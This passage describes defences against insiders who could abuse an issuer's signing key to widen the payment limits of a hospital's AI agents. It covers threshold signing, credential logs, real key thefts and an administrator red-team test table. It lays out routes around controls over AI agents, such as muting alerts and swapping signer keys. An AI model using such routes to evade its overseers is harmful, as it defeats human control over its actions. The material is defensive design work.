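An intrusion in 2023 shows how much power an issuer's key gives to whoever holds it. In May and June of that year, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to make its own login tokens. It used the tokens to break into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, describes the group as affiliated with China and concludes that the intrusion was preventable.

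Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand but stopped that year after the process contributed to a major outage. Nothing alerted staff that an old key was still active. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the token checks also let it open business and government mailboxes.

The State Department, which lost about 60,000 emails, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff had written their own alert rule, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but still did not know the answer when the panel finished its review in March 2024.

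Storm-0558 attacked from outside, but the key gave it the same power as a dishonest employee who runs an issuer. Proof of possession would not have stopped the forgery. Someone with the hospital's issuer key could put their own public key in a token's "cnf" field and then sign every request correctly.

A record of issued tokens works better. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives as many tokens as possible a unique identifier and stores it in a database, so a forged token has no matching entry. The Board also recommends replacing keys automatically and often, storing them in isolated systems and limiting how much each key covers. The hospital could use one issuer key for accounts payable and another for payroll, and have the payment system look up each token's serial number in the issuer's records. Whoever holds the signing key must not be able to write to those records,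 or they could add an entry for every forgery.

### Dividing the work

Separation of duties means no one person can complete a sensitive change alone. In the hospital, the finance department could write the envelopes, the security team could guard the issuer's key, IT operations could run the enforcement point, and internal audit could receive a copy of every alert. An envelope writer would then need someone else's help to put a false limit into effect.

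The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a similar division among agents, with separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is weaker evidence if they all run on the same model.

The division of roles can fail without anyone planning it. If a payables manager moves to the security team and keeps the old login, one person can both write envelopes and sign them. A small clinic may not have enough staff to give each role to a different person. Even in a large hospital, an IT administrator who can reset any password can log in as anyone. The signing keys should therefore be on devices that this administrator cannot reset.

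Delegation records need a similar division. The first version of *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording who authorised an agent's work, signs every step with the issuer's key. Such a record shows that the issuer recorded a delegation, but not that a particular agent made it, and anyone with the key could invent the whole history. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) requires signatures from both the party that delegates a task and the one that receives it, so a thief with only the recipient's key cannot claim a delegation that never happened.

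### Three signatures out of five

With threshold signing, a signature is valid only if a set number of key holders take part. The hospital could give keys to the finance director, the payables supervisor, the head of security, the IT operations manager and an internal auditor, and require any three of the five.

Having three people sign all 50 credentials every morning would take 150 signatures. They should instead sign a ceiling, a document that lists the 50 agents and the widest limits any of them may have. The issuer then signs the daily credentials by itself, and the payment system accepts one only if

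A(credential) ⊆ A(ceiling)

where A stands for the set of actions that each document allows. The issuer cannot exceed the ceiling, even if someone steals its key.

Suppose the finance department wants to raise the payment limit to $8,000 for the winter:

1. Finance writes version 13 of the ceiling, with an end date of 28 February.
2. Each signer's device compares it with version 12 and displays "payment limit: $5,000 to $8,000".
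3. The supervisor, the head of security and the auditor sign. The other two are on leave.
4. The payment system checks the signatures and confirms that 13 is higher than the current version number. Without this check, an administrator could reinstall an old ceiling with wider limits, because its signatures would still be valid.
5. All five signers receive a notice. The change takes effect after 24 hours unless one of them cancels it.

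The payment system can hold five public keys and count the valid signatures. Fernandez tested a counter of this kind, and it rejected all 1,000 attempts to combine one genuine signature with a forged one and all 1,000 attempts to count the same signer twice. Alternatively, each signer can hold a share of a single key. BlockSec, a company that sells blockchain security services, explains that the signers create their shares separately, so the complete key never exists anywhere. Each share produces a partial signature, and software combines these into one signature. A thief who copies two of the five shares cannot sign anything.

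To choose the threshold, suppose each signer has a 2% chance per year of approving a harmful change, through dishonesty or deception, and is unavailable 10% of the time. If the signers are independent, the chance that at least k of the five approve a harmful change is

P = Σ C(5, i) × 0.02^i × 0.98^(5−i), for i from k to 5

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from five.

| Signatures required | Chance per year that enough signers approve a harmful change | Chance that enough signers are available |
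|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 91.9% |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise, but the signers are probably not independent. If the finance director manages two of the others, one instruction could produce all three signatures. Even a 0.1% chance per year that three signers collude, or believe the same false story, would be about 13 times the figure in the table. Cryptography cannot help if three signers conspire, so the hospital should choose signers who report to different managers.

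An insider could also try to change who the signers are. In Fernandez's design, the software that runs the agents can read the list of signers' public keys but cannot edit it, and any change to the list needs a signed decision. When Fernandez registered a wrong key for one signer, the software rejected all 1,000 of that signer's genuine signatures. An attacker could do more harm by registering their own key under the signer's name and signing with it. Changing the list should therefore require three signatures from existing signers.

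### Deceived signers and emergencies

On 1 April 2026, attackers took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency trading and lending platform unrelated to the Drift chat tool in the previous section. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), written two days later from public records, reports that the platform required signatures from two of five people for administrative changes. The attackers misled two signers into approving harmful transactions in advance, without stealing their keys.

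Such approvals normally expire within minutes, but the attackers used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely. When the platform changed the members of its signing group on 27 March, the approvals collected so far stopped working. By 30 March the attackers had apparently obtained new ones. The platform had no waiting period, so two transactions gave them administrative control, and they withdrew the money in about 12 minutes.

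A third required signature would have made the attack harder, though the attackers had already deceived signers repeatedly. An expiry time and a 24-hour wait would have given the other signers a chance to notice the change. Fernandez's tests show that software can count signatures correctly, but the Drift theft depended on deceiving signers about what they were approving.

Signers need to see the change in words they understand. *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a standard that shows signers labelled fields instead of raw data, but adds that the theft from the exchange Bybit demonstrated the standard's limits. Thieves took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025, according to Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026). In the hospital, each signer's device should calculate the difference between the two ceilings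 itself, because an administrator who controlled a shared display could make $50,000 look like $5,000.

Urgent requests can push people to rush any of these checks. A caller might claim that a supplier of dialysis fluid will stop deliveries unless the hospital pays an $18,000 invoice today. If the signers rush through a higher limit for agent 17, that limit applies to every other invoice too. It is better for two members of staff to verify the invoice and pay it by hand, which leaves the agent's limits unchanged.

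Emergency access should let a single person suspend agents or lower their limits, but never raise them. It should expire after an hour and notify all five signers when someone uses it. If the hospital accepted two signatures in an emergency, an attacker would describe every change as an emergency, and the risk in the table would rise from 0.008% to 0.38%. An emergency account that lets one person change the ceiling would be worse, because it reduces the threshold to one.

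### Hardware key stores and external limits

A hardware security module can protect the issuer's key, much as a TPM protects an agent's key, and can log who used it. With either device, though, an insider who controls an authorised program can get signatures without copying the key.

The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how valuable access to a signing service can be. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that attackers posed as recruiters and tricked an employee into downloading malicious code. From that employee's computer, they used an internal AI tool to take over two engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a program that launched the theft of more than $6.3 billion. Fakti's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack*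 (2026) reports that the attackers had gained access to the service that signs transactions, and took 233 million units of the currency XRP from five wallets in four minutes. The attack relied on the access of employees who were insiders only in the unwitting sense that Martin and Mercer describe.

The hospital could set its hardware module to sign at most 60 credentials a day, which leaves ten spare for replacements. Changing that limit should require three of the five signers.

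The ceiling limits the damage if an attacker still gets the issuer to sign. Without a list of agents in the ceiling, someone with the issuer's key could invent 100 more, each with a $40,000 budget, and schedule another $4 million a day. The $1 million group limit described earlier would also stop most of that. But an administrator of the payment system might be able to switch off both checks, so the hospital should ask its bank to enforce a daily limit too, one that nobody at the hospital can raise alone.

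### Logs of every credential

Hash-chained activity logs record what agents did, but the hospital also needs a log of the credentials it issued. Such logs already exist for website certificates. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued them, and created hundreds of false ones. The industry responded with Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of issued certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have recorded it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

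A log helps only if somebody checks it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All 12 appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which sells a service that monitors those logs, did not notice them until outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates for numerical addresses, and Cloudflare had also left alerts off for some of its own domains because there were too many to review.

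The hospital's log is much easier to check, because it should gain only about 50 entries a day. The issuer can send each entry to a log outside the hospital, and the payment system can refuse any credential that lacks proof that it was logged. Every morning, a program run by internal audit compares the entries with the ceiling, where a 51st agent or a $50,000 limit would stand out. If the hospital wants to keep its payment limits private, the outside log should contain only hashes, and the auditor should have access to the full entries.

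*Notarized Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to actions. Each service an agent calls signs a receipt, and independent witnesses sign the log that stores it. An operator can then edit its own records but not the receipts. The design fails if every service colludes with the operator. The hospital's administrators may control all of its internal services, so the bank's payment record is the most useful independent evidence.

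### One administrator against the scheme

To test these controls, the hospital asks one administrator to raise agent 17's payment limit without anyone noticing. The administrator has a week to try, using their normal rights in the copy of the payment system. The auditor and the people who read alerts know that such tests happen, but not when.

Before the test, three signers approve a genuine increase and confirm that it takes effect after 24 hours. They then restore the $5,000 limit, and the administrator tries each of these routes:

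| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Change the limit to $50,000 in the register | The issuer refuses to sign, and the auditor gets an alert |
| Use the issuer's key to sign a $50,000 credential | The payment system refuses it because it exceeds the ceiling |
| Reinstall last winter's ceiling, with its $8,000 limit | The payment system rejects the old version number |
| Put their own public key in place of a signer's | The change fails without three existing signatures |
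| Turn off the ceiling check in the payment system | A separate program detects the new setting and alerts the auditor |
| Mute the alert for changed limits | The auditor gets a notice that someone muted it |
| Use the emergency account to raise the limit | The change fails, and all five signers get a notice |

After each attempt, the administrator has agent 17's harness schedule a payment of $5,000.01. Staff record whether the payment goes through and how long someone who does not report to the administrator takes to notice the attempt. An alert that only the administrator's team receives counts as a failure.

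The hospital then repeats the test with two administrators working together, and later with three. If two can get the payment through without an alert, the three-signature rule has a gap that staff still need to find.
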